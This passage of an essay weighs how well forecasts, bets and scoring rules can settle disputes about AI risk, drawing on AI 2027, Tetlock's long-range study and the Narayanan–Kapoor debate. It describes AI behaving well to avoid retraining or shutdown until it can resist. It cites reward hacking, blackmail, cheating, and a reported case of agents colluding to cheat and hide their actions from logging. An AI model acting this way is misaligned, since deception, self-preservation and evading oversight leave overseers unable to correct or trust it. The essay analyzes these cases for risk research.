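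Progress slower than the scenario counts little against its authors, because most of them expected it. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* gives their median dates for "strong AGI" when they published the scenario as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Lifland and Thomas Larsen. If we date the scenario's AGI to mid-2027 and use the middle of each median year, Kokotajlo's median implied 69% of the scenario's pace and the other two implied 36%. Progress at 65% to 75% of that pace is about what Kokotajlo expected and much faster than Lifland and Larsen expected.

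### Predictions of danger

All the numbers in the grade concern speed or money. The authors assessed the scenario's predictions about danger in words. They had expected AI in late 2025 to be good at hacking and able to help terrorists design biological weapons. They judged that AI had become very good at helping human hackers, though it was unclear how well it could hack alone. They considered the weapons prediction on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biology.

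In the scenario, AI models also flatter researchers and, in a few contrived demonstrations, hide evidence that they failed at a task. But in ordinary use there are no further incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when, for example, Google's Gemini told a user to die. One possible counterexample is from July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though it may not count because users had partly provoked it.

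These results provide little evidence about which camp is right, because a skeptic could have agreed with all of the predictions and no skeptic gave competing probabilities to compare. Nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong, as one reader commented under a copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

The most important prediction comes after the scenario splits into a hopeful ending and a deadly one. Both endings start from roughly the same premises, so events could match the scenario perfectly up to the split and we still wouldn't know which ending to expect.

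One of the misses in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* does bear on danger. By mid-2026 the leading company in the scenario has protected itself against criminal hackers and disloyal employees. The update judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached this standard, because neither was yet secure against AI agents. The world was behind the scenario in this respect, but that should make a reader more worried.

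### Opposite views and the same forecasts

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. In July 2025, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days at a workshop with the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, looking for strong disagreements about the near future. They found none, and this led to the joint essay in Asterisk.

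Both sides think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will outscore the best human experts on essentially all the benchmarks that AI companies were then reporting. Neither side would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They define strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything people can do as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply, and they all think it will probably not arrive before 2029. The scenario's authors only just agree, since by November 2025 their median estimates for its arrival were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

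Both sides also agreed that in early 2029 AI would not be able to discover new science independently. This forecast already looks doubtful after the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, although how much humans contributed to them is disputed. If the forecast fails, it will not favor either side.

In a survey of forecasts for 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. But people who disagree about whether AI will transform the world in a decade can still expect the same scores. Epoch AI adds that someone can expect human-level AI to take a long time and still expect rapid gains on benchmarks, if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

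Kapoor and Narayanan think AI could outperform people on tests of fixing software and still be unable to replace a programmer. They expect people to be better than AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between tests and real work but assumes a smaller one than they do.

The two sides expect their predictions to diverge once AI can do AI research by itself. The scenario's authors think each system will then help build a better one, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that abilities will rise very quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this process to run into limits such as a lack of real-world data. They also think people can manage AI's effects partly through controls that don't depend on the AI sharing our values. The scenario's authors expect such controls to fail against superhuman systems.

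### What would change their minds

Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if people build and deploy strong AGI within ten years. They also concede that recursive self-improvement would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan repeated this concession and defended the framework "unless and until" there is such a break. However, he also argued that no lab achievement by a company will suddenly put everyone out of work. If an AI built its own successor and employment hardly changed, the two sides could still disagree about whether the break had come.

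A commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* mentions an earlier and more concrete test. Narayanan reportedly said he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. This would be a useful crux if the two sides agreed on what "worked" means. For example, they could choose a thousand ordinary errands, including booking some flights to Paris, and require the assistant to fail no more often than a good human assistant would.

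*AI 2027* says its scenario will continue to be compared with real events and its dates adjusted. In the scenario, the leading company earns $55 billion a year and is worth $2.5 trillion by 2026. One version of the forecast also has AI completing programming tasks that take a person about three working weeks, with 80% reliability, by the end of that year. *AI 2027* expresses doubt that, even with these measures, anyone could be very confident by then whether a takeoff would begin in 2027.

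Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines lengthened during 2025 and then shortened. Kokotajlo's median date for one milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of faster progress in programming. The milestone is an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its programmers than give it up. Slow progress, though, would only make the three forecasters expect the danger later. To show that they were wrong about the danger itself, a critic would need different evidence, such as powerful AI that stayed under control when it had the chance to escape.

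### Bets against rapid progress

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has called *AI 2027* a work of fiction, has an unresolved bet with the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage about which of a list of difficult tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. *2025 in AI predictions* records an earlier forecast by Marcus that no single system would solve more than four of these tasks by the end of 2025. This forecast is more precise than most skeptical predictions, but it tests beliefs about what AI can do, not about how dangerous it is.

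The same collection includes failed predictions by enthusiasts. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and it did not. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof less than nine months after the deadline. Under the rules, his forecast did worse than a forecast of 5% would have, though he anticipated the proof better than someone who thought it would take decades.

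Some skeptics have bet against AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a wager with Michael Vassar, with the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz to settle any dispute. AI reached the gold-medal standard in time, so Vassar appears to have lost.

In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer's *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* challenged Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, to a bet covering the next three years. DeBoer says he takes extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him the effects now. A bet on AI's effects by 2029 fits that standard, but it has the same limitation as Marcus's, because an ordinary economy in 2029 might only mean that AI was arriving more slowly than Alexander thought.

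### Why these results count for little

A public bet requires a question that both sides agree to bet on. Yudkowsky and Christiano chose a mathematics contest because they had found a disagreement there, and their bet left out the questions they cared about more. Bettors are also self-selected. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.5% and has no strong opinion about next year's AI has little reason to bet publicly, so the skeptics we hear from are mostly those who expect slow progress.

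Grading your own forecasts is another problem, even for people who try to be fair. The *AI 2027* team published their misses and acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased when choosing the numbers for their newer model. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concludes that he had underestimated the speed of progress and that superforecasters had underestimated it even more. That admission is more believable than a high grade, but Todd also chose which forecasts to compare. It would be better for an outsider to do the grading, using rules fixed when the forecasts were made.

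Public predictions about danger are often too vague to grade. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a skeptic predicts that by the end of 2027 "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the kind of scare already present in 2025. This prediction is closer to the dispute over AI risk than any Olympiad question, but two people could live through the same year and disagree about whether it came true. Even careful bettors have trouble agreeing on clear terms. In his Olympiad bet with Christiano, Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while the final terms required an AI built before that summer's contest. Christiano called this the largest point of confusion in his clarifications on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

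A bet on catastrophe itself has a more basic flaw, since a concerned person who wins can't collect. The usual solution is for the skeptic to pay first. Suppose Bert, the skeptic, gives Anna $100 today, and she or her heirs repay him in 2100 if humanity is still here. Anna thinks there is a 20% chance she will never have to repay, so if we ignore interest, she should agree to repay anything up to $125. Bert thinks that chance is 0.5%, so he should accept anything above $100.50. If they settled on $112, both would expect to gain.

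Over 74 years, though, interest matters more than the risk. At 2% a year, $100 grows to about $430, and at 3% it grows to about $890. A difference of one percentage point in what Anna and Bert consider fair interest will affect the price more than their whole disagreement about the end of the world. A shorter bet avoids this but leaves almost nothing to bet about. The XPT's AI experts gave a median probability of 0.02% to AI-caused extinction by 2030. Someone who held that view and took $100 from a skeptic could afford to repay only two cents more than the $100 plus interest.

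## Why near-term accuracy may not carry over to long-run risk

The scores and bets so far favor neither camp, but one camp may yet win clearly. Suppose that by 2030 Anna has outscored Bert by enough that an onlooker favors her 20 to 1. The onlooker first trusted them equally, and so put the risk of catastrophe at 10.25%. If near-term skill carries over fully to judging long-run risk, that estimate should rise to about 19%. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that it carries over, the estimate should rise to about 11%. Critics of the proposal give several reasons to think the chance is low.

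### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Skill at forecasting 2028 may not carry over to forecasting 2100, and hardly anyone has checked whether it does. Open Philanthropy's *How feasible is long-range forecasting* looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much from them, because they were often too vague to judge and rarely included probabilities. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) asked experts what the field should work on, and one of the highest priorities was how to validate forecasts that have not fully resolved.

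Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored some forecasts over 25 years. Tetlock had collected them from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, some of them experts on the topic and the rest educated generalists. The 1988 and 1997 groups both forecast which of about 20 countries would test a nuclear weapon and declare themselves nuclear powers. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation.

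The table gives average errors on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (perfect) to 1. The base-rate rule gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases that changed. Nobody could have known that share at the time.

| Topic and horizon | Base-rate rule | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
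| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts' error was half the rule's. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. Expertise made no difference to the forecasts about borders, where errors also grew about two and a half times as fast. So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but knowing a subject well does not guarantee that someone can forecast it that far ahead.

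The year 2100 is three times as far away, and the study differs from the AI dispute in other ways. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly so that forecasters had some chance of success. Of the countries on the list, only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the experts' record depends heavily on those three. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Someone who put a risk at 0.1% and someone who put it at 3% would both have written zero, so the study can't show whether anyone can tell such risks apart.

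The 1997 group also forecast nuclear war, over periods of up to 100 years. The proliferation experts gave it a 5% chance within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. There was no war, so the experts scored better. But the two groups gave almost the same forecast for the full century, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record barely changes our estimate for 2097. In the AI dispute, by contrast, the groups disagree about 2100, so it would be useful to know which has the better record, but they often agree about the next few years, which makes that hard to establish.

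Tetlock and his co-authors reasonably argue against ignoring track records altogether. To give a good record no weight, we would have to be certain that some break with the past had destroyed all its value. We can't be certain of that, so a good record should count for something, but their data don't show how much it should count over 75 years.

### Events too rare to score

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to someone who doubts it. Two of them are counting similar past events, as car insurers do, and calculating from a theory. Scientists use both to assess asteroid risk, since they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur. Neither works for AI-caused extinction, which has no precedent and no accepted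 theory.

They also reject the remaining option, the forecaster's track record. If someone with an excellent record on elections announced that aliens would land within a year, we would not start expecting aliens, because skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to a completely different kind.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring cannot detect people who exaggerate small risks. In their thought experiment, a forecaster called F always gives the true probability. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. F and G forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G with the log score, and about a trillion with the Brier score. G's habit affects only one event in a hundred and worsens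 G's score only slightly each time, so luck on the other events has a much larger effect on the scores.

That number is so large mostly because of the setup. If F and G forecast the same events, their luck on the other 99% cancels out, and about 100,000 events are enough. If all the events have true probabilities below 1%, roughly 1,100 are enough.

In a simpler case that is closer to the dispute about AI, one forecaster gives each of a set of independent events a 0.1% chance, and another gives each a 1% chance. If 0.1% is correct, the first forecaster gains 0.0067 nats per question on average over the second and needs about 445 questions to reach odds of 20 to 1. If 1% is correct, the second gains 0.0141 nats per question on average and needs about 213 questions. A dispute between 0.01% and 0.1% would take about ten times as many questions.

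A large tournament could manage a few hundred questions, though the XPT had only 38 resolved questions, many of them not about rare events. Finding several hundred suitable events is harder. Organizers could ask about bank failures, coups and dam collapses to learn who exaggerates rare dangers in general. They would then have to assume that the same people exaggerate the danger from AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor question that assumption. Their objection about precedent is therefore stronger than their objection about scoring.

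A single kind of disaster provides very little data. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, there would still have been a 28% chance of getting through the 25 years from 1997 without one. That outcome is therefore less than 4 times as likely if the risk was negligible as if it was 5% a year. A war would have affected forecasters' scores much more than its absence did. Without one, Tetlock's proliferation experts had an average lead of 0.12 in log score over the other forecasters on nuclear war. If a war had broken out by 2007, they would have trailed by 0.58.

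*A case for nuanced risk assessment* defends forecasting in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Its author worked for Metaculus and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. The essay argues that numerical forecasts are useful even when nobody can score them, because other people can see how they change and ask what would change them. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, some commentators wrote that it would happen and others that it would not, and readers had no good way to combine their opinions. The Metaculus forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on February 11, 13 days before the invasion.

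The essay also describes someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. This person gives the attack a 1% chance. A 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today, ten times what the person claims to believe. The mistake supports the essay's argument, since nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible". However, consistency is a low standard that Anna and Bert both meet.

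Both sides of this exchange accept that skill at predicting AI milestones exists and can be measured. Narayanan and Kapoor even say such forecasts have a role in policy. They also say that if we must rely on anyone's extinction forecasts, we should choose superforecasters over AI experts, because domain experts forecast less accurately in past research. In the XPT's near-term scores, published a year later, the two groups were about equally accurate.

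### Agreement about arrival, disagreement about danger

Many near-term questions are about how fast AI will improve. To see how much they can tell us, we can split the risk into two parts, where A means that powerful AI arrives by 2100:

P(U) ≈ P(A) × P(U|A)

The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker systems. The table shows the results of applying it to the medians that Rosenberg and colleagues collected in 2023. In that work, "powerful AI" meant AI better than people at nearly all mental work.

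| | Powerful AI by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe if powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 88% | 20% | about 23% |
| Skeptical | 90% | 0.12% | about 0.13% |

The last column divides one median by another, so it is only approximate, but almost the whole gap between the camps comes from their beliefs about how dangerous powerful AI is. If powerful AI arrived tomorrow, a skeptic with these numbers would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.12% to 0.13%, and a concerned person would raise theirs from 20% to 23%. Even if a forecaster correctly predicted every advance for the next ten years, neither would have a reason to change their estimate by more than that.

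Speed matters more if people think an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one. Suppose Bert sees a 10% chance that powerful AI arrives before 2035 and an 80% chance that it arrives later. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it arrives early and just under 0.4% if it arrives later, perhaps because safety researchers and governments would have less time to prepare for an early arrival. Together, these give his overall estimate of 0.5%. If powerful AI arrived in 2034, his estimate would rise fourfold, to 2%.

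The skeptics in 2023 generally did not think this way about ordinary progress, although a very abrupt advance would have made them somewhat more worried.

The split also depends on what counts as AI's arrival. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger suggests that the camps may have imagined different degrees of progress despite reading the same definition. Most of the skeptics did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until after 2100, if ever. Under that definition of arrival, the camps would disagree about arrival as well as danger. Evidence on how quickly companies and governments hand over decisions to AI could then affect the dispute in a way benchmark scores do not.

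### When safe and dangerous AI look the same

Near-term questions about danger may be a poor test of long-run risk views for a different reason. According to one influential theory, AI systems could look safe until people can no longer control them.

The theory starts from the fact that developers train an AI by rewarding what it does. Many different goals could lead to the same rewarded behavior, so good behavior does not show which goal the system has. If a capable system understood its situation and had a goal its developers did not want, it could work out that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. Behaving well would then be the best way to protect that goal until the system could resist its developers, when it would no longer have a reason to pretend.

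Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a version of this theory in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the book's central difficulty is the gap between "before", when AI is too weak to kill us all and engineers can test their ideas, and "after", when those ideas must work the first time. The book compares AI systems to captive dragons, which will turn on their keepers once fully grown, however quickly they grow.

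Under Bayes' rule, the odds between two theories after an observation equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one theory divided by its probability under the other. If a safe system and a system that is waiting would both pass a safety test 99% of the time, the ratio is 1, so even a thousand passed tests leave the odds unchanged.

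However, not every dangerous system would be good at waiting. The table shows how ten years without a serious incident should change an illustrative set of beliefs.

| Possibility | Probability today | Chance of ten quiet years | Probability afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has safe goals | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| AI has dangerous goals and misbehaves early | 25% | 20% | 7% |
| AI has dangerous goals and waits | 25% | 90% | 31% |

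The total probability of dangerous goals falls from 50% to 38%, so the quiet decade is evidence of safety. Yet the probability that AI is waiting rises, because the quiet years have mostly ruled out the possibility that it has dangerous goals but isn't waiting. More quiet decades could never bring the total below one third. Someone who initially gave the waiting theory a 1% probability would end up much less worried, but because of that starting estimate.

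Yudkowsky's more general reason for declining to make many near-term predictions is that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, you can predict that you will lose to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. On this view, his record of predicting Olympiad medals or the economy is weak evidence about whether he is right that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

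The chess example is sound, but we are confident that a grandmaster will beat an amateur because it has happened many times. Nobody has watched a superintelligent AI reach any endpoint. Yudkowsky may be right that the path is harder to predict, but this does not show that he knows the endpoint, and it removes one way he could have earned our trust, which was by predicting the path correctly.

### The dispute over falsifiability

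Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the argument because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that a theory about current training methods should make testable predictions about current systems, and that without such predictions it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They do not demand to see a hostile superintelligence before believing in one. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares failed to foresee language models, or how easily developers would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that their theory had always allowed for this.

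Barnett and colleagues compare the theory to suspecting that a coworker who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Friendly behavior can't rule that out, but we dismiss the idea because we have no specific reason to believe it. They also doubt that AI systems will go abruptly from being easy to shut down to being able to take over the world. They point out that Microsoft fits neither description, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, when people can find and fix problems.

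A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay argued that many arguments about AI risk have to rely on logic, because there are good reasons to expect the dangerous behavior to be absent, or easy to counter, until systems are very capable. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such behavior in a test, critics dismiss the test as artificial.

The concerned camp's views differ in testable ways from the view that AI will remain a passive tool, but they may not differ until late from the view that AI will become a capable agent and turn out well. If so, the lack of early differences is no evidence for either the concerned view or this optimistic one, and both sides have to rely on their prior beliefs. The cookie comparison is an argument about those prior beliefs. Most of us know many coworkers and have never met a poisoner, whereas nobody has comparable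 experience with AI systems more capable than people.

This defense works only for a theory that makes clear predictions. Someone who would count both good and bad behavior as confirmation has to divide their probability between them, so the evidence will favor a rival who put most of their probability on the behavior that occurred. In the table above, ten quiet years favor safe goals over dangerous goals by 1.6 to 1, because the believer in dangerous goals was unsure whether to expect trouble.

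Theories of this kind do make some predictions about the years before the danger. One is that AI systems will exploit flaws in how people grade them, which is known as reward hacking. Systems now do this, and some people credit Yudkowsky with foreseeing it. A commenter on the Forum copy disagreed, citing a 1998 paper on training a simulated cyclist to ride to a target. The cyclist was rewarded for moving closer but not penalized for moving away, so it rode in circles. Researchers knew about the problem before Yudkowsky wrote about it. If most experts would have made the same prediction, its success is little evidence for his theory.

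Other evidence is open to both interpretations. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien motives in cases such as an AI model that resorted to blackmail, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all distinctly human. Both sides accept that the events happened but disagree about which theory made them more likely. For the next case to help settle this, they would need to state beforehand how likely each theory makes it.

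A more informative prediction is that systems will hide their misbehavior from the people overseeing them. In 2026, according to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to take tests separately instead set up an unauthorized message board, cooperated to cheat, and found ways to keep OpenAI from logging what they did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of AI as a passive tool. It also fits the expectation of Barnett and colleagues that people will discover problems while they can still correct them, since the systems misbehaved early and were caught.

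To separate the remaining views, forecasters could predict whether, after such a discovery, a model trained not to cheat stops cheating or cheats only when it believes nobody is watching. A person who expects iteration to work should give the second result a low probability, and a person who expects AI to learn concealment should give it a high one. Researchers can test this with hidden monitoring, provided the model does not recognize the test. If a system can recognize every test, the likelihood ratio returns to 1, and the result no longer favors either view.

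### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning that helps prevent a disaster can make the person who gave it look wrong. Suppose Anna warns that AI will cause a certain kind of disaster by 2030, while Bert thinks the danger is small. Governments respond to Anna's warning with strict safeguards, and no disaster happens. Bert may have been right, or Anna may have helped prevent the disaster.

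Part of this problem comes from confusing the chance of a disaster with its chance if no new safeguards are adopted. Suppose Anna gives the disaster a 30% chance without new safeguards and a 5% chance with them, and thinks there is a 60% chance that governments will adopt them. Her actual forecast is then 15%. If she announces 30% because it might persuade people to act, a scorer will treat that as her forecast, and if the disaster doesn't happen, her score will be worse than her actual forecast would have earned.

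Conditional questions fix this, because a scorer counts only the forecast for the condition that occurs. Bert might forecast a 1% chance with the safeguards and 2% without them. If governments adopt the safeguards and nothing happens, the odds shift toward Bert by only 1.04 to 1. They would have shifted by 1.4 to 1 if his forecast had been scored against Anna's public warning.

But the conditional question can't replace the missing test. If Anna is right, her expected lead would be 0.58 nats on the question about a world without safeguards and 0.04 nats on the question about a world with them. Adopting safeguards therefore removes the question that was 14 times as informative, so the more often people follow Anna's advice, the less anyone will learn about whether the safeguards were needed.

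Conditional questions can also mislead us about whether the safeguards worked. Suppose safeguards halve the risk of disaster everywhere, from 40% to 20% in places where AI is already causing trouble and from 4% to 2% elsewhere. If only the troubled places adopt them, disasters will occur in 20% of the places with safeguards and 4% of the places without. Even if the forecasts are accurate, a reader who takes them as measures of cause and effect will wrongly conclude that safeguards are harmful. To measure the effect, researchers have to compare similar systems with and without safeguards, ideally by assigning the safeguards at random in controlled tests.

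A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that even the idea of a world without safeguards is unclear for AI. We can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody tries to deflect one, and we can describe carbon emissions if nobody has any incentive to cut them. But AI companies try to make their systems controllable simply because customers want products that do what they are told. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far. Forecasters can answer a question about a specific safeguard, such as an outside inspection before release, without describing a world in which nobody takes any precautions.

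Near misses offer another way to learn from disasters that didn't happen. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the nuclear forecasts as though Iran had acquired a weapon, the one alternative history that they and their colleagues found moderately plausible, and the experts' advantage grew slightly. But people's judgments of near misses depend on what they already believe. Among the 34 forecasters in 1997, those who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile also tended to see many more moments when the Cold War almost became a nuclear war (a correlation of 0.79).

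The camps could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what counts as a near miss with AI, such as an automatic monitor stopping a system as it tries to copy itself to an outside server without permission. They could then forecast how many such attempts the monitors will stop each year. Anna would get credit for predicting a danger that the safeguards contained, and Bert would get credit if the monitors had nothing to stop.
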